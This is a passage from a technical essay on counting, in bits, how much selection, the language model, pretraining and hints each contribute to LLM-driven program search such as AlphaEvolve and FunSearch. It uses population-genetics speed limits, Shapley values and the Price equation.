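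A loop could reach the full 202 bits on a suitable task. Suppose a program consists of 100 independent functions and its score is the sum of their separate scores. In each generation, the loop writes ten versions of the next function, keeps the best and doesn't change it again. The final program contains 100 such choices, each worth 2.02 bits.

### Why search loops fall short of the ceiling

Most programs don't keep their gains this neatly. At the other extreme, each child could be a complete rewrite that keeps nothing from its parent. The last winner is then the best of ten new programs, worth 2.02 bits, and the other 99 generations contribute nothing to it. If the system instead returned the best program from the whole run, that program would be the best of 1,000, worth 8.5 bits.

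A toy model covers the cases in between. Each child keeps a fixed fraction of its parent's lead over the average unselected program and adds a random, normally distributed change. The changes are sized to keep the spread of scores in an unselected lineage constant. If selection picks the best of ten children each time, the lead grows until each generation loses as much as it gains. If children keep half the lead, the winners level off about 2.7 standard deviations above the unselected average, or roughly 5 bits. If they keep nine-tenths, the winners reach 6.7 standard deviations, or 33 bits. For comparison, the best of 1,000 fresh draws averages 3.2 standard deviations above. Returning the best program of the run, rather than the last winner, would raise the loop's figures somewhat.

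If children keep the whole lead and each edit simply adds to it, the final scores diverge by 171 bits after 100 generations. The remaining 31 bits of the ceiling describe how much each edit contributed, which can't be determined from the total score.

AlphaEvolve's edits preserve most of the parent's text but may not preserve its score, since one wrong line can make all 26 circles overlap. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a parent's score advantage its children inherit in a language-model loop. An experimenter could measure this by having the proposer edit parents with a wide range of scores, then checking how strongly the children's scores depend on the parents'.

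On a plateau, where no child beats its parent, selection still supplies bits but the score doesn't rise. Suppose that half of all edits break the program and the other half leave its score unchanged. Choosing a working child out of ten then supplies 0.99 bits per generation, or up to 99 bits in 100 generations. If an edit is as likely to produce a working program from a broken parent as from a working one, an unselected lineage ends with a working program half the time, and the final divergence is only about one bit. If breakage is permanent, an unselected lineage almost never ends with a working program, and the final divergence is about 90 bits. In both cases the loop returns a program no better than the one it started with. A large bit count against an unselected lineage may therefore reflect only that selection kept the program working.

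If all ten children work and have equal scores, choosing among them supplies no bits. Selection also cannot supply more bits than it takes to reach the problem's best possible score. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, may have encountered this limit on a problem from mathematical analysis. Independent sampling, a simple sequential method and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, all reached a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. After the researchers reformulated the problem to search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

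An archive also divides the budget. If 1,000 evaluations are split evenly among ten islands, each island gets 100, enough for ten generations of ten children. Selection within an island can then supply at most about 20 bits, and choosing the best of the ten islands at the end adds only a few more. Each lineage runs for fewer generations, but the search is better protected if one gets stuck.

Many systems also choose parents partly for diversity, which supplies fewer bits than choosing by score alone. In the sequential method that Gideoni and colleagues tested, prompts contain a random subset of the earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. If half the programs run, choosing one for the prompt supplies one bit. The experimenter uses scores only at the end, to pick the best program.

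### Speed limits in population genetics

Population geneticists have been asking how fast selection can supply information since long before anyone applied it to programs. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic constitution would arise by chance. He concluded that it accumulates in proportion to the "substitutional load", the loss of fitness a population bears while a better gene variant replaces an older one. The formula had already appeared in the summary of Kimura (1960), *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*:

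$$H = \frac{L_e}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,L_e\ \text{bits per generation}.$$

Kimura estimated the load *L*ₑ at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that about 10⁸ bits had accumulated in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, which implies roughly one generation a year.

In a 2022 postscript to his 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden restated its main result, that the genetic information expressed in part of an organism can't increase faster than a rate set by the selection pressure on that part. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses a simpler argument. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, one in eight survives, so selection supplies at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits, per generation. The formula for sampling until a program passes a threshold also gives 3 bits when one program in eight passes.

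Computer simulations didn't fit this limit well. In one by Wei Dai, mentioned in a note added to the essay, parents mixed their genes at random and the better half of each generation survived. The information the population could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, much faster than the essay's argument allowed. A summary of the dispute on the discussion site LessWrong suggested that Worden's result might require further conditions or might be wrong.

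Later work explains the discrepancy. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, used the same chain rule as above but applied it to a whole population instead of a single lineage. For a population of *N* individuals, the information gained in one generation satisfies

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,\langle C\rangle.$$

Here *k* is the number of parents drawn under selection for each child, either one or two. The cost *C* is the divergence, in bits, between choosing a parent under selection and choosing one at random, and the brackets denote its average. Kimura's and Worden's limits correspond to *C* alone, without the factor *N*. With an effective population of 10,000, two parents per child and a cost of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's rate. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome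 in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, since some of the selection was probably too strong to be efficient or changed direction over time.

The older limits do apply when selection is very strong. Suppose a beneficial gene variant starts in one individual out of 100. By chance it would take over the population one time in 100, so making its takeover certain supplies log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Selection can achieve this in one generation by letting only the carrier reproduce. This repeats the same 6.64-bit choice for each of the 100 offspring, 664 bits in total, but the final population reflects only one such choice. Weak selection over many generations wastes much less because it acts mainly on the outcome rather than on the path to it. In the best case it gains *N* bits per unit of selection cost, compared with one bit for strong selection.

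The same waste can occur in a search loop. If the archive holds 100 programs and the next 100 prompts all use the best one as parent, the loop makes the same 6.6-bit choice 100 times. All the children then descend from one program, and the archive loses the other 99 lineages. Hledík and colleagues note that in genetic algorithms, selection above a certain strength speeds up early progress but reduces the long-term gain, because the population loses diversity. The children in the 100-generation example also descend from one program at a time, so its high ceiling doesn't by itself make it the best design.

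The rate also depends on recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits David MacKay with showing that recombination lets a population gain information faster than reproduction from a single parent. Without it, beneficial changes in different lineages compete, and only one lineage can take over the population. Hledík and colleagues also recover the inverse-square pattern from Wei Dai's simulation, for weak selection and frequent mutation.

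Gains spread over many genes can require very little selection. In a simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining genes maintained 88 bits of information with an average of 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Selection shifted each gene's probabilities by less than a tenth of a bit, but these shifts added up across the genes. Programs are harder to improve this way because their lines usually depend on each other, so half of one good solution combined with half of another may not run.

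FunSearch puts two earlier programs in every prompt, so *k* is 2 and its limit can exceed that of a single lineage. Its temperature rule lets us calculate how many bits each choice supplies. For two clusters whose scores differ by the temperature *T*, the rule supplies 0.16 bits more than a coin toss, and for a difference of 3*T* it supplies 0.72 bits more. At 0.16 bits per choice and two choices per prompt, a million prompts allow up to 320,000 bits. This figure is illustrative, since a real archive contains more than two clusters and their scores change during the run, but it is far more than the 6,570 or so bits needed to specify every character of a 1,000-character function. The number of selection events therefore probably doesn't limit FunSearch. Its results depend more on how many of those choices still affect the final program.

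## What the language model supplies before and during the search

The ceilings on selection leave out everything the model learned from human code. To count what the model contributes, we need a baseline that lacks this knowledge, such as the generator of random valid programs. For a target score *s*, the model's contribution in bits is the logarithm of a ratio of two tail probabilities:

$$C(s)=\log_2\frac{P_{\text{model}}(\text{score}\ge s)}{P_{\text{random}}(\text{score}\ge s)}.$$

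The model's share equals the optimization power counted from the random generator minus that counted from the model. For the grid with one extra circle, the illustrative counts were 116 and 6 bits, so the model would contribute up to 110 bits and selection the other 6.

The model's contribution can't exceed the total number of bits measured against the random generator, so even a good model can't score high on an easy target. If one random program in eight already succeeds, a model that always succeeds contributes only 3 bits. The contribution is negative if the model produces successful programs less often than the random generator does, for example because it keeps returning the parent unchanged.

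In a search loop the model mostly edits existing programs, so we can apply the same ratio to a single edit. We fix a parent program, then compare the chance that the model's child reaches the target with the chance that a random mutation of the same parent does. Both chances are far larger than 2⁻¹¹⁶, so an experimenter can estimate them directly.

### Repairing a broken program in one edit

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) came closest to such a measurement in *Evolution through Large Models*, which predates FunSearch. They gave the same broken program to a genetic-programming operator and to a language model, and counted how often a single edit repaired it. The model was small, with 300 million parameters, and was trained on code changes from GitHub to predict a change from the file and the programmer's message describing it.

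The test program checks whether an odd number of its four input bits are ones by adding the bits and taking the remainder after division by 2. Lehman's team planted up to five bugs in it. The first four each misnamed an input variable, for example `c1` instead of `b1`, and the fifth changed the divisor from 2 to 3.

Lehman and colleagues found that the success rate of random mutation falls exponentially as bugs are added. With five bugs, none of 100,000 mutations repaired the program. The model could repair all five in one edit. Its success rate held steady as the four naming bugs were added and dropped only with the fifth bug.

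Random changes never repaired all five bugs in 100,000 trials, so a random repair takes at least 15 bits. If the model succeeded one time in 100 (an invented rate), its repair would take 6.6 bits, and the model would contribute at least the remaining 8.4 bits.

The random repair probably takes more than 15 bits. The correct function has nine parts: four variables, three additions, the remainder operation and the number 2. Suppose a mutation changes each part with probability 5/9 and draws each replacement from ten options. A full repair must change five parts correctly and leave the other four alone, but the four variables can be in any of 24 orders because the order of addition doesn't matter. The chance of a full repair is about one in two million, or 21 bits. Repairing a single bug takes about 8 bits if the mutation rate is lowered to 1/9 to suit it, so each further bug adds roughly 3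 bits.

The model's changes depend on each other, so the bits don't add up this way for it. Once it has changed `c1` back to `b1`, it is very likely to correct the other three names the same way. The divisor is a different kind of mistake and needs a separate insight. In a second test, on a quadratic formula with plus signs turned into minus signs, adding another bug again made random repair much less likely but left the model's success rate unchanged.

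The comparison favored the random operator in two ways. Lehman and colleagues tuned its mutation rate by hand for each problem and restricted it to swapping one part for another, which is all these bugs required. But only the model could use the program's written description and the message "Fixed bugs", so part of its advantage came from these hints. Genetic programming also has more sophisticated operators than the one they used.

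The result is mainly of historical interest, because even in 2022 larger models available from OpenAI did better on the same test. A current model would presumably repair this program almost every time. Its contribution would then be nearly all the selection needed to find the repair by random mutation, or 21 bits under the assumptions above, and further improvements to the model could add almost nothing. Measuring today's models this way would require much harder repairs, which random mutation would make too rarely for its success rate to be estimated by sampling.

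### Pretraining, memorized solutions and hints

The log-ratio does not distinguish general skill from a solution the model has read, or from help in the prompt. We can separate these by placing two more probabilities between the random generator and the model in use. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the random generator reaches the target, and *p*₁ the chance for a model that learned from ordinary code but never saw a solution to this problem. Let *p*₂ be the chance for the actual model with a plain task description, and *p*₃ its chance when the prompt also contains hints. Then

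$$\log_2\frac{p_3}{p_0}=\log_2\frac{p_1}{p_0}+\log_2\frac{p_2}{p_1}+\log_2\frac{p_3}{p_2}.$$

The terms on the right are the bits from general pretraining, from memorized solutions and from hints. For the circle grid, suppose the four chances are 2⁻¹¹⁶, 1/256, 1/64 and 1/4 (the last three are invented). Pretraining then supplies 108 bits, memorization 2 and hints 4. These shares would generally change if we added the sources in another order.

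Lehman and colleagues isolated part of the pretraining term in an experiment with Sodarace, a simulation in which robots made of masses and springs try to walk. They described the robots in a Python format that was absent from the pretraining data, so memorized solutions could play little role. They trained two 300-million-parameter models on walker programs, one already pretrained on ordinary code and the other starting from random weights. They then gave both models the first half of the code for walkers from unseen runs and had them complete the rest.

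For one of these walkers, a rolling wheel, the model without pretraining produced no valid completion in 1,024 attempts, even after training on about 95,000 walker programs. A valid completion from this model therefore required at least 8.4 bits of selection. The model also did much worse than the pretrained models on average over three such tests. Pretraining on general code therefore helped with a kind of program absent from the pretraining data.

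How well the model's training carries over to the search depends on how people set up the task. Lehman and colleagues first had programs add entries directly to a Python dictionary of joints and muscles. They then replaced the dictionary with a small class whose methods add the parts, which looks more like ordinary Python, and the model's edits became more useful. Both formats could describe the same robots, but the class made the better ones more probable under the model. The person who designs the format therefore influences how many bits the model contributes, without giving it any hint about the solution.

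Memorization is much harder to isolate. The ideal comparison would use a second model trained on the same data with every solution removed, but nobody seems to have trained one for a program-search benchmark. This is already a problem for circle packing, because AlphaEvolve's arrangement has been public since 2025 and a newer model may have been trained on it. If such a model wrote out the published coordinates one time in 1,000 (an invented rate), a score of 2.6358 would count as only about 10 bits relative to that model, even if the model were poor at geometry.

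A memorized arrangement raises the model's tail probability for every threshold up to its own score and none above it. A sharp drop just past a published record would therefore suggest memorization, but it would not prove it, because any program that the model writes often causes a similar drop at its own score, as the plain grid does. An experimenter could also test for memorization by changing the problem slightly, for example by widening the square into a rectangle with sides 1 and 1.1. The published coordinates would still be legal there but no longer close to optimal, while real skill at packing circles should transfer.

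Hints are the easiest source to test, since the experimenter only has to change the prompt. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, studied how much example code helps when a language model designs optimization algorithms. They first used a method called AttnLRP to find which parts of a prompt matter. It traces each piece of generated code back through the network and divides the credit for it among the words of the prompt. They applied it to six open models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, on five problems.

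Per word, the most influential part of the prompt was always either the parent program's code or the short strategy instruction, which tells the model to refine that code or invent something new. The passage containing the parent's score was the least influential for every model, and a word of code had between 3.5 and 12 times as much influence as a word of that passage. If this holds for search loops in general, selection affects the model mainly through which programs it puts in the prompt, and the scores shown with them matter little.

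Huang and colleagues then built a search around good example code. The search keeps a single current algorithm and replaces it whenever a new proposal does better. It starts from one of five established algorithms, and every tenth proposal refines one of these five instead of the current algorithm. The team compared this search with six other methods, including ShinkaEvolve, which all started from a plain random-search program. Each method could submit 100 algorithms for each of 47 problems, 23 with binary variables and 24 with continuous ones.

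The search with examples had the best average rank in five of six comparisons, which used three different language models. It builds on LLaMEA, so LLaMEA is the closest control. The scores below measure how quickly an algorithm reaches a range of targets, relative to the best method on each problem, which scores 1.

| Language model | Binary: LLaMEA | Binary: with examples | Continuous: LLaMEA | Continuous: with examples |
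|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.880 | 0.871 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.897 | 0.918 | 0.727 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.779 | 0.959 |

The methods had the same number of proposals but different information. On the binary problems, Huang and colleagues even chose the five examples separately for each problem, from published rankings. The advantage therefore shows how much good starting code helps, but is weak evidence about whether a simple search beats an elaborate one. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the best examples from the set. Returning to the examples every ten proposals worked better than using them only at the start or refining only examples.

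In one run, introducing a single example moved the search to a different region of program space. The 41st algorithm, which came from that example, had little in common with the previous 40, and later algorithms closely resembled it.

The continuous examples included textbook methods such as differential evolution and particle swarm optimization, which were almost certainly in the training data of all three models. Showing the models the code still helped two of them a great deal. Knowledge in the weights counts toward the tail probability only to the extent that the prompt makes the model likely to use it, and the examples raised that likelihood. The relative scores can't be converted into bits without the share of proposals above a fixed threshold, both with and without the examples.

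The prompts never named the benchmark or the individual functions, which made it harder for a model to recall a tailored solution. A model might still recognize the benchmark, because the prompts for continuous problems gave its usual search range of −5 to 5.

### When the search changes the weights

FunSearch never changes its model's weights, so selection can influence the model only through the prompt. If someone deleted the archive, the model would propose programs exactly as well as it did at the start of the search. Other systems also train the model on the results of the search, so some of what selection achieved stays in the weights.

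In 2022, Lehman and colleagues collected the edits whose results had earned a place in the Sodarace archive and trained the model further on them. A larger share of its edits then produced code that ran, and new searches found better walkers and more kinds of them. They used one round of this training because early tests suggested that further rounds would add less.

Newer systems train the model during the search, using reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to one prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. ThetaEvolve can do this while it searches for circle packings. According to *From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026), TTT-Discover weights the rewards exponentially so that the best responses dominate the update. When TTT-Discover picks an earlier state to build on, it also considers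 the best result reached in one step from that state.

This training makes it harder to divide credit between the proposer and the evaluator. In an invented example, the original model reaches a target once in 1,024 responses and the trained model once in 32. A program that just meets the target counts as 10 bits of selection when measured against the original model, but only 5 against the trained one. Someone who didn't know about the training would credit the missing 5 bits to the proposer's skill, although they came from the evaluator's scores during training. To avoid this, the bit count should keep the original model as the base distribution, and a matched budget should include every response used in training.

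The same problem can arise before a search begins. Yuan and colleagues mention methods that train a model on the records of earlier searches and then use it in new searches. Even if its weights then stay fixed, the model carries the results of selection that its current user never ran. Ordinary pretraining is a looser version of this, since programmers test their code and mostly publish what works.

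### Trained generators against a frozen one

Yuan and colleagues tested how much a model gains from training during the search, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on four tasks. In the traveling salesman problem, a program chooses the next city on a short round trip. In vehicle routing, the programs guide a solver that plans delivery routes for trucks with limited capacity. Online bin packing involves assigning each item to a bin as the item arrives. The goal in orienteering is to collect as much prize as possible on a route of limited length.

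Each search used 2,000 responses in 500 groups of four, including responses that failed to run. There were six conditions with seven random seeds each, for a total of 168 searches. In the frozen condition, the archive and prompts developed as usual but the weights never changed. The other five conditions used the same search rules and training procedure and differed only in the reward:

- Native: the reward of CALM, the framework they built on, which pays for beating the best parent in the prompt and penalizes failures.
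- Validity-only: plus one for a program that runs and minus one for any other response.
- Factorized: a mixture of validity and the gain over the best parent.
- Tail-weighted: an exponential weighting adapted from TTT-Discover.
- Search-value credit: the new reward that the study proposes.

Search-value credit rewards a response for its likely use later in the search. The reward is zero unless the program runs and enters the archive. Otherwise, it is an estimate of how often the selection rules would pick the program as a parent. The search draws the main parent from the ten best programs with probability inversely proportional to rank, so the best has a 34% chance and the tenth about 3%. A program outside the top ten can still receive a nonzero reward, because in half of all crossovers the search chooses the second parent by how much its written idea differs from the first parent's.

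Compared with the frozen model, the searches with this reward ended as follows. In every row, a positive benefit means that training helped.

| Task | Frozen | Search-value credit | Benefit of training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman, tour cost | 6.222 | 6.193 | 0.028 | 0.003 to 0.054 |
| Vehicle routing, route cost | 9.14 | 8.92 | 0.224 | −0.139 to 0.586 |
| Bin packing, excess bins (%) | 1.38 | 0.97 | 0.417 | −0.023 to 0.857 |
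| Orienteering, prize | 14.84 | 14.79 | −0.047 | −0.226 to 0.132 |

Search-value credit had the best average of all six conditions on the first three tasks, but on orienteering the frozen model beat every trained one. The interval excludes zero only for the traveling salesman, where the benefit is less than half a percent of the tour cost and where earlier results had guided the design of the reward. Comparing search-value credit with all five alternatives on all four tasks gives 20 intervals, 15 of which include zero. Three of the other five are comparisons with the factorized reward, which on every task did worse on average than no training. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used without training, also did worse than search-value credit on the two routing tasks, with intervals above zero.

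Yuan and colleagues then ran each search's best program on new problem instances. On 1,000 new traveling salesman maps of the original size, the trained searches' advantage over the frozen condition shrank from 0.028 to 0.004. The interval for this comparison includes zero for all 15 combinations of task and problem size they tested. Some of the trained searches' gains may therefore have been specific to the instances used during the search.

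Final scores depend on the generator's skill and on everything else in a search. To test the generators alone, Yuan and colleagues took 128 traveling salesman prompts and 64 vehicle routing prompts from a frozen search and gave every final model the same prompts with the same parents. With training off, they drew four responses per prompt. The table gives the share of all responses that beat the best parent in the prompt, averaged over seven trained models per reward. The bits, calculated for this report, are the logarithm of the ratio of each share to the frozen model's share.

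| Reward | Salesman: runs | Salesman: beats parent | Bits over frozen | Routing: beats parent | Bits over frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-weighted | 90.0% | 12.6% | +1.49 | 13.8% | +1.24 |
| Search-value credit | 81.1% | 8.7% | +0.95 | 13.1% | +1.16 |
| Validity-only | 94.8% | 7.8% | +0.80 | 9.4% | +0.69 |
| Native | 96.5% | 2.9% | −0.64 | 7.7% | +0.39 |
| Factorized | 96.3% | 2.4% | −0.92 | not tested | – |
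| Frozen | 60.0% | 4.5% | 0 | 5.9% | 0 |

The gains of up to 1.5 bits per edit come from past selection, though they now look like the proposer's own skill. They could matter over hundreds of edits, but they are small compared with the selection that produced them. In the tail-weighted condition, the weights on each group of four responses diverge from equal weights by exactly one bit, unless more than two responses tie for best. Over 500 groups, that is up to 500 bits of selection.

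The frozen model's traveling salesman result comes from 23 successes in 512 responses, so sampling error alone could shift every figure in that column by about 0.6 bits in either direction. Search-value credit beat the native reward by 5.8 percentage points on the traveling salesman task and 5.4 on routing, and both intervals exclude zero. It scored lower than the tail-weighted reward on both tasks, but those differences could be due to chance.

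Part of the gain comes from writing code that runs more often. The frozen model's code ran in only 60% of its traveling salesman responses. Search-value credit raised that share to 81%, which accounts for 0.44 of the 0.95 bits gained, and the other 0.52 come from better programs among those that run. With the validity-only reward, 0.66 bits come from running code more often and 0.14 from better programs, about what one would expect from a reward that ignores quality.

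Training on the native reward made this generator worse at improving traveling salesman programs. It learned to write code that almost always runs, but 85% of its valid programs scored exactly the same as the best parent. Under this reward, a new program that matches the parent's score earns zero, while a failure or a worse program loses points. Matching the parent's score avoids a penalty, so it may have been the easiest behavior to learn.

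Models that did better on single edits did not always produce better searches. The tail-weighted models improved on their parents most often, but their searches ended with worse averages than those of the search-value credit models on both tasks. These differences could also be due to chance. The native models did worse than the frozen model on single traveling salesman edits, but their searches ended with a slightly lower average tour cost. One likely reason is that a search also builds on programs that are not immediate improvements. In the search-value credit runs, more than 90% of the responses added to the archive had not beaten their best parent. CALM admits any working program whose score differs from every score already stored, so later improvements can descend from edits that the single-edit test counts as failures.

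The most direct test of what the weights retain is to start a new search with nothing else carried over. Yuan and colleagues did this with three final models trained with search-value credit on the traveling salesman problem, starting each search from the initial program with an empty archive and no further training. These searches differed from the frozen-model searches with the same seeds only in using the trained weights, although the first group of four responses still came from the original weights because of a loading delay. All three ended with lower tour costs than their frozen counterparts, by 0.002, 0.059 and 0.041.

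The average benefit was 0.034, about the same as in the full searches, but the interval runs from −0.038 to 0.106. If training had no effect, three wins out of three would still happen one time in eight. The restarted searches also worked on the same task as the original ones, so they don't show whether the stored bits would help with a different problem.

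## Dividing the credit between model and selection

In best-of-*n* sampling, the bits divide exactly between the model and the selection step. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the random generator of valid programs reaches a given score, and *q* the chance that one response from the language model does. Then

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p_0}=\log_2\frac{q}{p_0}+\log_2\frac{1}{q}.$$

The terms on the right are the model's contribution, which was 110 bits for the grid, and the selection still needed, which was 6 bits. The split works because the prompt is the same on every draw, so *q* stays constant regardless of earlier scores.

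Even here, the model's contribution depends on the winner's score. A model might be 2⁴⁰ times as likely as the random generator to reach a modest score and 2⁵⁰ times as likely to reach a high one (invented figures). If drawing more responses raises the winner's score from modest to high, the model is credited with 10 more bits even though it hasn't changed.

### Why the split fails in a loop

In a search loop, selected programs go into the next prompt, so *q* changes during the run. As an invented example, suppose the random generator would match the final program with probability 2⁻⁷⁰, and the model, given only the task description, would match it with probability 2⁻²⁵. By the last generation, the prompt contains a strong parent, and the model's probability has risen to 2⁻⁴.

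The equation holds for both values of *q*, but the shares differ. With the original prompt, the model's share is 45 bits and selection's is 25. With the last prompt, the shares are 66 and 4. The model's larger share includes 21 bits that it could supply only because earlier selection had found the parent. With the original prompt, those 21 bits count toward selection, although the model wrote every program that selection had to choose from. If the system also trains the model during the search, selection changes *q* through the weights as well as the prompt.

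### Four versions of the same search

Another approach is to run the search with and without the model, and with and without selection. Without the model, random mutations replace its edits. Without selection, the system makes the same number of edits but ignores the scores when it picks parents, and it returns the last program. The entries below are invented averages, in bits relative to an average random program.

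| | No selection | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutations | 0 | 12 |
| Language model | 40 | 70 |

The model alone gives 40 bits and selection alone gives 12, a total of 52, but the full system reaches 70. The other 18 bits appear only when the two are combined. This could happen because random edits destroy most of what selection gains, while the model's edits preserve more of it. The ceiling on selection bits would be the same for both kinds of edits, but more of those bits would remain in the final program when the model makes the edits.

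The credit for these 18 bits depends on which part we add first:

| Method | Model | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Add the model first | 40 | 30 |
| Add selection first | 58 | 12 |
| Shapley average | 49 | 21 |

Adding the model first suits a team that already samples programs from a language model and is deciding whether to build a search loop. For them, the loop adds 30 bits. Adding selection first suits a team that runs genetic programming and is considering a language model, which would add 58 bits.

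Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could join. With two parts there are two orders, so each part receives half of the 18 extra bits. The shares always add up to the total, and a part that never changes the result receives nothing.

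The average is a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict how many bits would be lost by removing a part. Removing the model would reduce the total by 58 bits, compared with its 49-bit share, and removing selection would reduce it by 30, compared with its 21-bit share. The two losses add up to 88 bits, more than the system's total, because each includes the 18 bits that require both parts.

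Researchers have applied Shapley values to language-model agents, though apparently not to divide the bits in a program search. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides an agent's success among its planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. The values for the first three correlated at 0.67 to 0.81 with ratings from another language model, which is encouraging but not an independent check of how much credit each module deserves.

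*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports tests of all 32 combinations of five agent components. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the planning component had a Shapley value of −0.057, meaning it lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average. But adding planning to the other four components cut accuracy from 42% to 24%. Each accuracy is uncertain by about ten points because only 100 questions were used. Even so, the 18-point drop is more relevant than the average to deciding whether to remove planning from the full system.

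The shares also depend on the unit. Suppose the programs worth 0, 12, 40 and 70 bits score 20, 70, 85 and 90 points on some task. Selection alone then adds 50 points and the model alone adds 65, but together they add only 70, so their gains in points mostly overlap. In bits, they add 70 together, more than the 52 they would add separately. The model's Shapley share is 70% in bits and 61% in points.

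### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have a way to divide credit using the records of a single run. The Price equation, named after George Price, splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. For program search, let *z* be a parent's score, *w* the number of children it has, and Δ*z* the average score of its children minus its own. Then

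$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w},$$

where a bar or *E* denotes an average over the parents. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages. It is positive when better programs have more children. The other term, called the transmission term, measures how children differ from their parents, which in a search loop is the proposer's work.

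Consider an archive of four circle programs, with invented scores:

| Parent | Score | Children | Children's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | – |
| B | 2.2 | 0 | – |
| C | 2.4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| D | 2.6 | 3 | 2.62, 2.5, 1.9 |

The parents average 2.30. If we count each parent once for every child it has, the average is 2.55, so the selection term is +0.25. The children average 2.33, which makes the transmission term −0.22. The total change is +0.03.

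The model can do better than random mutation even when the transmission term is negative. Suppose random mutation had edited the same parents, and three of the four children had crashed and scored zero, while the fourth had tied its parent D. The children would average 0.65, and the transmission term would be −1.90. Compared with random mutation, the model added 1.68 to the average. Using the Price equation to credit the model therefore requires a baseline for the proposer, just as a bit count does.

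Selection also can't produce a new best score by itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that without mutation, average fitness rises only until it equals the best fitness already present. In program search, a new best score, such as the 2.62 above, always enters through the transmission term, even in a round where that term is negative. The paper also shows that with mutation, average fitness isn't certain to rise unless mutation is very rare.

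The split itself is partly a convention. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, also gives another exact version:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z')}{\bar w}+E(\Delta z),$$

where *z*′ is the average score of a parent's children. The transmission term now weights all parents equally, including those that had no children. To use it, an experimenter would have to prompt the model with A and B as well. If their children averaged 2.2 and 2.3, the selection term would be +0.045 and the transmission term −0.015. The total is still +0.03, but selection's part has fallen by more than four-fifths.

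The two versions divide the credit differently because children in this example inherit only about a fifth of a parent's lead. The original equation attributes the chosen parents' whole lead to selection, and the loss of most of it to the proposer. The alternative attributes to selection only the part of the lead that the children inherit.

The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers the alternative because it keeps the effects of selection out of the transmission term. Frank sees uses for both but gives a case where the alternative misleads. If very sick animals never reproduce but would have unusual offspring if they did, the alternative counts a change that never happened. It does the same with programs A and B, crediting the model with improving them even though the model never received them in the actual run.

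When the prompt contains several earlier programs, an experimenter also has to decide which of them count as parents of the new one. Frank allows fractional parentage, so each of the two programs in a FunSearch prompt could count as half a parent. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) extends the equation to cases where membership among parents and offspring is a matter of degree. But the experimenter can't tell from the log whether the model took half its ideas from each program. A complete rewrite may have no real parent, and Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's extension of the equation, which Frank describes, adds a third term for such offspring.

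*Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) applies the equation to evolutionary algorithms to separate the effect of selection from that of the operators that produce offspring. For this purpose, the equation has one advantage over bit counts, which is that its terms can be added from one generation to the next. We count a program that stays in the archive as its own unchanged child.

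The equation's main drawback is that it tracks the average score, while the user of a search loop receives the best program. If D's weakest child had crashed instead of scoring 1.9, the average would have fallen to 1.855, but the user would still have received the program that scored 2.62.

We can partly correct this by letting *z* be 1 for programs above some threshold and 0 for the rest, since the equation works for any measurable property. But the shares then depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 2.45, one parent in four qualifies, three-quarters of the children come from that parent, and half the children qualify, so selection contributes +50 percentage points and transmission −25. With a threshold of 2.61, no parent qualifies and one child in four does, so the entire 25-point gain is credited to the proposer, even though selection picked the best parent three times.

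Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity but argues that identities can still be useful. For program search, this means we can use the equation to divide a change that took place, but not to predict how a run would have gone without the model or without selection.

### Programs that run their own search

When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in search mode, each program was itself a search with a fixed time budget, so most candidate constructions never passed through the model or the archive. If a program tests a million random circle arrangements and keeps the best, its search supplies about 20 bits relative to a single random arrangement, but AlphaEvolve would record only one proposal and one score.

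A bit count over programs treats this inner search as part of the program's quality, so most of the credit goes to whatever produced the code. A count over arrangements shows how much of the work was computing time. An experimenter could separate the program's contribution from that of computing time by running the same program for less time. In the random-search example, cutting the run from 100 seconds to one would leave 10,000 tests and remove about 6.6 bits, without changing the model or the outer selection step. A more sophisticated inner search might lose many more bits or almost none.

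The search mode also passes the best construction so far to each new program, which tries to improve it. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this may favor programs that search broadly early in a run and programs that make small refinements later. The final construction often depends on a whole sequence of programs, and the last program might not find it from a random start.

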